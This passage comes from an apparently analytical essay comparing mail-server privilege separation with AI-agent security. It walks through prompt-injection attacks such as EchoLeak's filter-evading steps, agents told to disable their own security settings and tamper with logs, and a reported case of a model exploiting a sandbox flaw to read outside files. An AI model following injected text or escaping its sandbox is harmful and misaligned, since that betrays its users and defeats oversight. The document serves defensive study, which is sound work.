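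Other OpenBSD programs place stricter limits on the messages between their processes. *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD* (Obser, 2023) describes dhcpleased, which obtains a network address for the machine. Its privileged parent accepts four types of message from the process that faces the network. One contains no data and only makes the parent reload its settings. The other three contain data of a fixed size, such as a number that identifies a network interface. If the size is wrong, the parent assumes that an attacker has taken over the other process, and shuts down. An attacker could still send the number of the wrong interface, but could not fit a command in the message.

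A mail server can't be quite so strict, because it has to pass on addresses of varying length that strangers choose. But it doesn't have to accept the command or the account from the same source. qmail-lspawn looks up the account itself, and Postfix's local delivery program looks up the command.

### SMTP smuggling

Two mail servers can also interpret the same data differently, even if neither has been broken into. SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (December 2023) presented an attack that Timo Longin had adapted from a similar one on websites. It depends on how a server recognises the end of a message.

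In SMTP, commands and message text travel over the same connection. The sending server marks the end of the text with a line that contains only a dot, and the receiving server treats whatever follows as commands. The standard requires each line to end with a carriage return and a line feed, but Unix programs use only the line feed. Sendmail accepted this shorter form decades ago, and Postfix and Exim later did the same to stay compatible with programs that relied on it, according to Venema (2024), in *SMTP Smuggling*.

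Suppose one of Maria's customers has its email hosted by a large provider, and an attacker opens an account with the same provider. The attacker sends Maria a message containing a dot on its own line with non-standard line endings, followed by SMTP commands and a second message that names the customer as its sender. The provider's server recognises a dot as the end of a message only when the line endings are standard, so it passes all of this on unchanged as the text of one message. The server at Maria's company also accepts the non-standard line endings, so it ends the first message at the dot, carries out the commands that follow, and receives the second message.

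The provider checks that its users send mail only under their own addresses, but it doesn't check the second message because it treats that message only as text. The forgery then passes the check on Maria's server because it came from a machine that the customer's domain has authorised.

SEC Consult tested twelve email providers. GMX, which has about 20 million users, passed on one of the non-standard endings, and some other providers accepted it as the end of a message. Longin could therefore send a Fastmail account mail that appeared to come from GMX's administrator. The same trick worked for web.de addresses, because web.de had authorised GMX's servers to send its mail. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling* (2025) that such shared infrastructure makes the problem worse.

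The attacker gains only a false identity and doesn't take over either server. But the cause is similar to that of the OpenSMTPD flaws: one program passes on text that the next interprets as commands. It was also unclear who should fix it. GMX and Microsoft changed their servers promptly, while Cisco told SEC Consult that its product's behaviour was a feature. Postfix's maintainers learned of the attack only when SEC Consult published it, days before the Christmas holidays. SEC Consult later acknowledged that it had misjudged how many servers were affected.

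A stricter rule for line endings stops the attack but can also block legitimate mail. CERT/CC's *SMTP end-of-data uncertainty can be abused to spoof emails and bypass policies* (2024) quotes the makers of SurgeMail, another mail server, who had added their lenient rule so that old or badly written programs would work. Sendmail's developers made it stricter by default in version 8.18.1 and warned that mail from some servers might no longer arrive. Postfix's fix is off by default in versions before 3.9, and by default it exempts machines on the company's own network. Postfix's developers were still fixing remaining cases in September 2026.

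### How added features wear a design down

Bernstein released qmail 1.03 in June 1998 and never published another version. It has no encryption, no login for users who send mail from elsewhere, and none of the later methods for detecting forged senders. Other programmers wrote patches to add these features, and some eventually combined the patches into complete packages. Roberto Puzzanghera, known as Sagredo, maintains one of the most popular of these packages.

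In April 2026 the security company Calif had an AI system audit this package, using Anthropic's model Claude. According to Calif's *We Asked Claude to Audit Sagredo's qmail. It found a RCE* (remote code execution), the request was two sentences long. After 101 minutes the system had found a flaw, written a working attack and a patch, and produced a report.

The flaw was in a feature from October 2024. Some mail servers offer encryption that doesn't work, and trying it again for every message wastes time. The feature records each such server by creating an empty file named after it. To create the file, qmail-remote built a command containing the server's name and ran it in a shell.

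The programmer had put quotation marks around the name so that the shell would not interpret it. This doesn't help if the name itself contains a quotation mark. People don't put quotation marks in their machines' names, but DNS allows almost any character. An attacker could register a domain, give its mail server a name with a command inside, and make encryption fail. The command then ran when qmail tried to send any mail to that domain, even an automatic reply.

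It ran under the qmailr account, which handles outgoing mail, and the attacker did not get root. But Bernstein had this account in mind in 2007 when he regretted having reassured administrators about intruders. Pham (2026), in Calif's technical report, writes that an attacker could read queued messages and change qmail's settings to redirect mail. The feature is optional, although the package's documentation recommends it. *CVE-2026-41113* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the affected versions as those from October 2024 to early April 2026, when Puzzanghera fixed the flaw.

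Calif points out that the original qmail never starts a shell this way, and that a careful human reviewer would have found the bug. Following Bernstein's rule against parsing would also have prevented it, since a program can create a file without a shell. Pham recommends removing the shell, which leaves a much simpler set of rules to get right. The suggested patch still has to reject names that contain a slash, because the operating system treats a slash as the start of another directory.

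Bernstein's guarantee covered only his own code. A patch can leave the accounts and processes as he designed them and still add a new place where a stranger's text is run as a command. Nothing in the design forces the programmer who writes the patch to notice this.

Compatibility had a similar effect on the other servers. OpenSMTPD accepted addresses without a domain to suit existing mail programs, and kept mbox because other software relied on it. Unangst thinks the OpenBSD developers had the right principles, such as removing old interfaces, but sometimes gave them up for practical reasons.

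Old workarounds can also outlast their purpose. In September 2026 Venema removed one from 1999 that affected how Postfix runs other delivery programs, writing that the problem behind it "hopefully no longer exists". The workaround could make Postfix leave an empty user name out of a command. Every later item then moved up one place, and the other program could read one value as another.

### Text that becomes an instruction

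| Flaw | What the stranger supplied | What interpreted it as an instruction | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSMTPD, CVE-2020-7247 | A sender address | A shell that the parent process started | Root |
| OpenSMTPD, CVE-2020-8794 | A reply from a remote server | The code that reads queue files | Root |
| SMTP smuggling | The text of a message | The receiving server's command parser | A false sender address |
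| Sagredo's qmail, CVE-2026-41113 | The name of a mail server | A shell that qmail-remote started | The qmailr account |

The attacker did not break through the boundary between accounts or processes in any of these cases. Provos and colleagues warned about the channel between the parts, but they were considering an attacker who already controlled the unprivileged part. An attacker targeting OpenSMTPD did not need that control, because the unprivileged part passed the attacker's text along as part of its normal work. Prompt injection follows the same pattern, except that the text reaches a language model instead of a shell.

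Privilege separation still affected the outcome, because the damage depended on where the attacker's text was interpreted. In Sagredo's qmail, the shell ran with the privileges of the process that had received the name, so the attacker gained only that process's account. In OpenSMTPD, the text reached a shell running as root. A programmer who divides a server therefore has to know which account each process runs under and which processes will interpret a stranger's text as instructions.

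Checking the text beforehand is a weaker defence than it seems, because the programmer who writes the check has to know every character that some later program will treat as special. That program may change years afterwards, as OpenSMTPD's delivery code did. It can also be unclear which part of the code should do the checking. Unangst describes another OpenBSD flaw from the same period, in the functions that verify passwords. Three pieces of code handled the input, and a reviewer who read any one of them could reasonably have assumed that another was checking it.

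## How far does an agent resemble sendmail?

Many AI agents have sendmail's structure, in which one program reads text from strangers and has all the privileges. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars, files and messaging accounts. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw with three similar agents and found the same basic loop in all four.

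### The agent loop

Suppose Maria runs such an agent and messages it from her phone, asking it to check the new mail and answer any questions about deliveries.

1. Her message reaches the agent's gateway, which checks that she may talk to the agent. A timer can also start the loop, for instance every morning.
2. The harness assembles the text for the model, called the context. Besides the standing instructions, tool descriptions and Maria's request, it includes the agent's notes from earlier sessions and the recent conversation.
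3. The model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, and the result joins the same context. This step repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps.
4. The harness sends the answer to Maria.

The stranger's email enters at step 3, as the result of the tool that fetches mail. On the next pass the model processes it together with Maria's request, and the harness runs whatever tool call the model produces. The gateway can't prevent this because it checks who sends messages to the agent, whereas the stranger sent an email to Maria and the harness fetched it.

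The standing instructions usually include rules against obeying such text. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies these rules, so text that arrives later can override them.

Injected text can also outlast the session. These agents keep notes in text files and condense a conversation when it no longer fits into the context. If part of a stranger's email gets into the notes, the harness will include it in later sessions as the agent's own memory. OpenSMTPD had a similar weakness when it saved a remote server's reply in the same file as its own delivery instructions.

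Users can extend these agents with skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with programs attached. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, each the most popular of its type. OpenClaw has the broadest range of features. IronClaw is a reimplementation designed for security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small agent whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container that restricts its access to the machine.

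The attacker in these tests knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine. In eleven of the sixteen attacks, the attacker is someone whose messages the agent already accepts. In the other five, the agent has a malicious skill. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted because they don't expect models to reliably resist manipulation in the foreseeable future. Their tests therefore show what a harness permits once its model follows an attacker's instructions, but not how often a stranger's email would get the model to do so.

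The researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine and restored it to the same state before every attack. They monitored the operating system directly, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Aim of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or downloaded code (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
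| Get at the data of other users or skills, or the agent's memory (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's code and settings, or secrets on the machine (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Send messages or fetch web pages (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tamper with logs or evade a security audit (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All attacks (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacks the features they target, so its result looks a little better than it is. One attack didn't apply to Nanobot.

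The agents that confined their tools blocked most attempts to reach the machine's files and secrets. But two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user asked for a secret that another user had told the agent, and got it. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to a third person.

All four agents put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, so the output of one tool can influence the next tool call. All four also enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who can influence that code may be able to get around the limits. On OpenClaw and IronClaw, for example, the researchers simply told the agent to change its own configuration file and disable security measures. Sendmail's checks on users' files had a similar weakness.

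The main tests used a single open-weight model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, six of the seven successful attacks on IronClaw still worked, but only five of the sixteen on OpenClaw did. They conclude that a substantial part of the attacks depended little on the choice of model. That conclusion fits IronClaw better than OpenClaw, although the researchers had no budget to adapt the failed attacks to GPT-5.5. With the new model, IronClaw still looked up the other user's secret, but gave the attacker only a redacted version.

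By late April 2026, five months after its release, OpenClaw had more than 100 CVE entries. Five were critical and 41 were high severity.

### Flaws in the harness

Some attacks on agents don't depend on misleading a model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) examines OpenClaw's harness as ordinary software. The researchers collected all 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May. This number is higher than the CVE count because an advisory doesn't need a CVE number. They recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of the advisories.

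Of these 446 flaws, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest group, 77 flaws, let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 let an attacker reach files outside the intended directory, and 30 let an attacker insert commands. All three kinds are familiar from mail servers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that such flaws are dangerous in an agent harness because the code that builds the prompt, interprets the model's output, loads skills and checks permissions all runs with the full privileges of the user who started the agent. The harness has no internal boundary to contain a fault in any of these parts. In one case, OpenClaw inserted the name of a working directory into the model's standing instructions, so whoever chose the name could write some of the instructions.

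The researchers also wrote rules for two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, to find flaws of this kind. They tested the rules on 217 advisories published after the ones they had studied. The rules raised the share that Semgrep detected from 21.7 to 66.8 percent, and CodeQL's from 13.8 to 75.1 percent. The counting was lenient, because any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's code from June, the scanners produced about 7,200 warnings. The researchers checked 50 of them, and 6 were correct.

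The study covers only OpenClaw, so other agents may have fewer flaws. OpenClaw's 602 advisories in fifteen weeks also don't show that it is many times worse than sendmail was in the 1990s, because the number depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. The programs' similar structure is better evidence of a resemblance, since in both, a mistake in almost any part can let an attacker do everything the program can do.

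### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could steal a company's confidential data by sending an email to one of its employees. The company only had to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and any files the employee has access to. The attack, called EchoLeak, got past several safeguards, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*:

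1. The stranger's email contains instructions that look like an ordinary business request to the employee. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injection, but it doesn't flag this wording.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and puts everything into the same context.
3. Following the email, the model writes confidential details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter misses one way of writing them.
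4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's chat window tries to load it automatically. The request for the image contains the confidential details.
5. The window only loads images from approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages from elsewhere, and it forwards the request to the stranger's server.

The employee didn't have to click on anything, and Copilot had no tool for sending email. The Teams service was a confused deputy, because it used its approved status on behalf of a stranger who had none. No part of the system broke the file-access rules. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and the damage came from combining that data with a stranger's text. The researchers said an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

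Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. It had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind in a product companies were using. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, but those stole data only when the user clicked a link.

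The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), puts EchoLeak in a general category for injection flaws, in which a program fails to neutralise "special elements" in text before another program uses it. That description fits the OpenSMTPD flaw well, because the shell treated certain characters in an address as special. EchoLeak is a weaker fit because, although Microsoft could repair the link filter, the email that misled the model consisted of ordinary sentences.

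### Injection without a coding error

A mail server's parser follows fixed rules, so a reviewer can check the code against them and a programmer can correct the faulty lines, as sendmail's programmers did after Dowd's discovery. A language model has no such lines to check or correct, and nobody could write a complete rule for which sentences in an email are instructions the agent should ignore, because ordinary emails are full of requests. If a customer asks Maria to confirm a delivery date, for example, she probably wants her assistant to help.

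Pirch and colleagues compare the problem with one that computer hardware has largely solved. Processors can mark a region of memory as data, which prevents any code an attacker puts there from running. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to mark text as data for a language model.

Training can still make injection succeed less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, mostly from 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its answer to the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

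The participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger normally wouldn't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for attacks that have to work in a single turn.

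Most figures for newer models come from the companies that develop them. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and later covered Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the July results for Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a result OpenAI published in October.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
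|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, without safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
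| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Not given | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was far more vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. There, the attack success rate rose from 17.8 percent on the first attempt to 78.6 percent over 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8 percent chance, success would be almost certain after 25. That the rate reached only 78.6 percent after 200 suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. An average is therefore a poor guide to how safe one particular agent is.

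The results also depend on the attacker's skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an automated attacker called Shade attacked agents at 85 points where a stranger could plausibly insert text. Because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, the report advises caution in comparing the results across models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the common tests had become too easy for the company's latest models, so OpenAI trained its own attacker to find the remaining weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

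Opus 5's result in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, is the most encouraging. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could still be about 2 percent. A stranger can also send many companies many emails at almost no cost, and needs only one to work.

Bernstein never proved that qmail was free of bugs, but it had few enough to serve its users well for years. Better training could make agents' mistakes similarly rare. For now, a programmer who gives a model access to strangers' text should expect it to occasionally follow instructions in that text, even if the rest of the software has no bugs.

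### An actor that interprets text

The program that starts qmail's local deliveries never interprets the message. The part of an agent that acts is usually a model, which chooses tool calls by interpreting text. That makes it more like the shell that ran part of an email address as a command in OpenSMTPD.

Chehade could propose starting OpenSMTPD's delivery programs without a shell because delivering mail doesn't require one. An agent without its model would be ordinary software that can't handle requests in plain language. Input to a model is also harder to filter than input to a shell. A shell gives special meaning to a limited set of characters, so a programmer can at least try to list them all, but the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier with a change of wording.

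Splitting an agent into two models doesn't necessarily keep a stranger's instructions from reaching the model that can use tools. If the first model reads an email and summarizes it for the second, the summary may repeat the stranger's instruction, and the second model may follow it.

A model can also cross a boundary without an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a partner testing its model Mythos 5.1 had seen it exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A mail server's delivery program may contain bugs, but it doesn't look for ways around its restrictions. An agent's designers have to consider that the model might, as well as the risk from the stranger's email.

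### Powers that Unix accounts don't divide

Privilege separation in mail servers relied on existing Unix accounts, so an attacker who took over qmail's delivery to Maria would get only her account. Maria's agent starts with the powers of that account, because it runs as Maria or holds her passwords and access keys. It can read her mail and write in her name. Unix doesn't have separate accounts for Maria's different tasks, such as answering delivery questions and opening the price list, so it treats both as the same user opening her own files.

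Pirch and colleagues found that NemoClaw's container protected the agent's program files and the machine's secrets, which are things an operating system can protect. But it didn't prevent the agent from sending a message to a stranger, because sending messages is part of the agent's normal job. The operating system can block a network connection, but it can't distinguish a reply that Maria wants from one that contains her company's prices.

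The harness would therefore have to divide Maria's powers itself. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool and skill its own permissions, so that a weather skill can't read private email and a skill that writes summaries can't use the network. The four agents' permissions are still rudimentary. IronClaw, for instance, has only four for its sandboxed tools. More detailed permissions bring a problem also seen on mobile phones, where users tire of approving requests and grant more than they should.

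If an agent serves several people through the same harness under one account, the operating system can't keep their conversations apart. In all four agents, one user could obtain another's secret this way. Because qmail delivered each message in a separate process, it largely avoided this problem.

### Steps that depend on what the agent reads

A mail server does the same job for every message, so Bernstein and Venema could decide in advance which privileges each program needed. A stranger who sends mail chooses the recipient and the text but can't add a step to the process.

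Maria's agent may not know which powers it needs until it has read the email. If a customer writes that an order went to the wrong address, the agent may have to look up the order, check the delivery company's website, and ask the warehouse for a replacement, while another email may need only a short reply. An agent with just the powers for short replies can't handle the first email, but if the programmer gives it the powers for every email that might arrive, an attacker can use them too by sending a malicious one.

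Skills don't make the sequence predictable either. As Pirch and colleagues explain, a skill is a description, not a program, and the model decides at each step which tool to call. The same skill can therefore lead to different calls, depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

Limiting the agent to tools relevant to its task would stop some attacks, but the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe used harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing. An agent that sorts email has good reason to mark messages as read, and in their example doing so harmed the user. To block that action, the harness would need information about whether Maria wanted that particular message marked.

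Some agents have this problem less than others. An agent that only sorted Maria's incoming mail into five folders would follow steps nearly as fixed as a mail server's. The harness could run the model once for each message, accept only the name of a folder as output, and move the message itself. An injected instruction could then put an email in the wrong folder, but it couldn't send anything. An agent resembles a mail server less as the user gives it more freedom to decide what to do next.

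### Which of Bernstein's routes remain open

Bernstein's three routes to fewer security holes were to make fewer mistakes, to write less code and to trust less of it. Developers can make fewer mistakes in the harness, which is ordinary software, and the advisories for OpenClaw suggest that its developers still have many to fix. Better training of the model reduces successful injections, but it gives no way to confirm that none remain.

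Writing less code can also make the harness safer, although the four agents are weak evidence for this. Nanobot, which has a small core, failed against seven attacks and OpenClaw against sixteen, but the researchers had also switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default. Pirch and colleagues warn that moving functions out of the core improves security only if the new parts have fewer powers. Otherwise the same amount of code can still do the same damage. A shorter harness also doesn't change the model, which can still make a tool call in response to text written by a stranger.

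The most promising route is trusting less code, because it doesn't require a model that never follows a stranger's instructions. In Maria's agent, the model is part of the trusted code because its output can use any of her accounts. The programmer can change this by removing either the model's access to those accounts or its exposure to text from strangers. Removing the access would prevent the agent from doing much of what Maria wants, but the model can keep it if a separate component reads her mail and passes on only the information the model needs.

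## What is gained if the acting model never reads untrusted text?

The strictest way to divide an agent is to keep every stranger's text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. A second model reads the text, and the acting model gets only names for the results, such as "summary 1", and can't read the results themselves. Instructions in an email therefore can't reach the acting model. But the stranger still influences the content behind the names, and the acting model may pass that content to a tool.

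### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design with three parts. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads text from strangers and has no tools. Willison assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that runs both models, calls the tools and stores the results.

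Suppose Maria asks for a summary of her latest email:

1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs a call that fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The controller fetches the email but doesn't show it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
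4. The privileged model outputs a reply to Maria that contains the name VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays it.

If the email contains an instruction to attach a price list, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't open files or send mail. But it can still write a false summary that might persuade Maria to paste private data into a stranger's website. The design also fails if Maria copies a stranger's text into her own request. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant more complex, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

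Mail servers use names in a similar way. Postfix's processes, for example, pass each other a file name instead of the message. The quarantined model resembles Bernstein's confined address extractor, but the sender was allowed to choose that extractor's output anyway. An agent may use the quarantined model's output to decide something the stranger who wrote the text has no right to choose, such as who receives a confidential file.

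### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

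The privileged model plans the steps: find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the privileged model never reads the notes. But the attacker can get the quarantined model to return a different address or document name. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted, but sends a confidential file to the attacker.

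*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of protection involved in the example. Control-flow integrity means the planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those tools, such as a recipient or a file name, or the values that decide between alternative steps. Dual LLM provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security. qmail also runs its programs in a fixed order, but the sender of a message is supposed to choose its recipient and text, whereas someone who wrote meeting notes shouldn't get to choose who receives the user's files.

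Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs, four of which protect the plan in this way. In the simplest, the model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results. In "plan-then-execute", it commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and then fills in the arguments as results arrive. The other two are Dual LLM and "code-then-execute", in which the model writes its plan as a program. (A fifth design, map-reduce, is a special case of Dual LLM with a separate quarantined model for each document. The sixth removes the user's request from the context and is meant for attacks in the request itself.)

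Plan-then-execute only partly belongs to this family, because the model that fills in the arguments may read untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has committed to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Injected text can't make it run a third command, but could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### How CaMeL protects the arguments

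CaMeL, Debenedetti and colleagues' system, is a code-then-execute design that also protects the arguments. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. The program uses a restricted form of Python, a language that models write well. For Bob's document, the program would have a line for each step and named variables for the notes, the document's name, the address and the document.

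A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter runs the quarantined model, which has to return a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address. This rules out returning a paragraph of instructions, but not returning the attacker's email address.

The interpreter therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. If the program computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter records that too. The address in the example came from the notes, so it is untrusted even though it has the right format.

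Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, the policy receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns either "allow" or "deny". The policy is ordinary code, so a persuasive email has no effect on it. Willison suggests a policy that always allows the agent to fetch an email but lets it send one only to a trusted recipient. For an unknown recipient, the system can ask the user. A policy can also block the agent from sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

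With a policy of that last kind, an attacker who controls the meeting notes can do the following:

| What the attacker tries to do | One model with all the tools | Dual LLM | CaMeL with a policy on who may read what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step, such as deleting files | Possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| Have the document sent to the attacker | Possible | Possible | Only if the attacker may read it |
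| Have Bob sent a different document | Possible | Possible | Only if Bob may read it |
| Prevent Bob from getting the document | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The labels can't prevent every wrong result, because the notes are the only record of what Bob wanted. A false document name and the correct one come from the same file, so they have the same labels.

Replies to strangers are even harder to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who tells an email assistant to reply with the information the sender wants. Hidden text in the sender's email could make the assistant add other private information to the reply, encoded in characters the user can't see. Checking the recipient doesn't help, because the reply goes to the person the user intended. A policy that keeps private data from outsiders would block the attack, but also a legitimate reply based on the same private emails.

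### Errors in the labels

Sendmail's code for tracking where addresses came from had bugs, and qmail avoided most of the problem by leaving permissions to the operating system. But CaMeL's interpreter has to do all the tracking itself, because Unix doesn't record which email a value came from.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in it. The first concerns steps that a program skips. Suppose a variable starts as "true" with a public label, and the program changes it to "false" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as depending on the balance. If a later line emails an outsider whenever the variable is true, the email reveals that the balance is high.

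The second gap is outside the interpreter, in the code that CaMeL uses to retry failed runs, which doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and with enough attempts the whole secret can leak. Both leaks require a program of a suitable form, which an attacker can't write directly, so they are less alarming than the injection that CaMeL prevents. But they show that a developer can't assume the labels are right just because ordinary code produces them.

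Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They produced a computer-checked proof that this label tracking is sound for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The proof covers the interpreter, which is also the harness that calls the model.

### FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity

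*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives every message, tool result and variable one label for trust and another for secrecy. The planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, so FIDES does not require a complete program in advance.

If the agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. A secrecy label can list who may read a document. If Maria, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both.

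FIDES hides a tool result behind a variable name only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. The planner might see the trusted fields of an email, for example, while the body stays hidden. The planner can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the label of what it has read, and the policy may block later tool calls.

Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if it comes from trusted data, and information may leave only if everyone who receives it is allowed to read it. Developers can set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing a message body based on a web search. The secrecy policy doesn't prevent injection by itself, but it limits what an injection can leak.

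*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) also divides credentials. Its system, PFI, gives a trusted and an untrusted agent separate access tokens, the credentials that online services check. The trusted agent's token gives it access to everything the user has allowed. The untrusted agent has no access by default, but a developer can allow it to search the web or read a shared folder.

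This resembles qmail's separate accounts, because the limit doesn't depend on what either model outputs. If Maria's files are on an online drive, the drive itself can refuse the untrusted agent's request for the price list. Unix has no separate accounts for Maria's different tasks, but access tokens can play a similar role if the service offers narrow enough permissions.

The trusted agent sees a data ID, such as DATA0, in place of untrusted text. If it uses a data ID in a call that the untrusted agent couldn't make itself, PFI shows the user the hidden text, its source and the proposed action, and waits for approval. The user can also suspend the strict division for a particular text, such as a program's installation instructions, by letting the trusted agent read and follow it.

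In Kim and colleagues' tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at least one attack succeeded against an ordinary agent on 81 percent of tasks, and none succeeded against PFI. But they counted an attack as failed whenever PFI alerted the user, so the result assumes that users read the alerts and refuse. PFI produced about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks about every tool call. Someone who gave PFI twenty tasks a day would get about thirty alerts. Debenedetti and colleagues list the burden of such alerts on users among CaMeL's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies, and say that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

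### What the protection costs

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel applications. It tests security by injecting instructions into the data that tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But the adapted CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

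Much of this cost comes from the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports how many of the 21 Slack tasks CaMeL and a newer system called ELBA completed without an attack:

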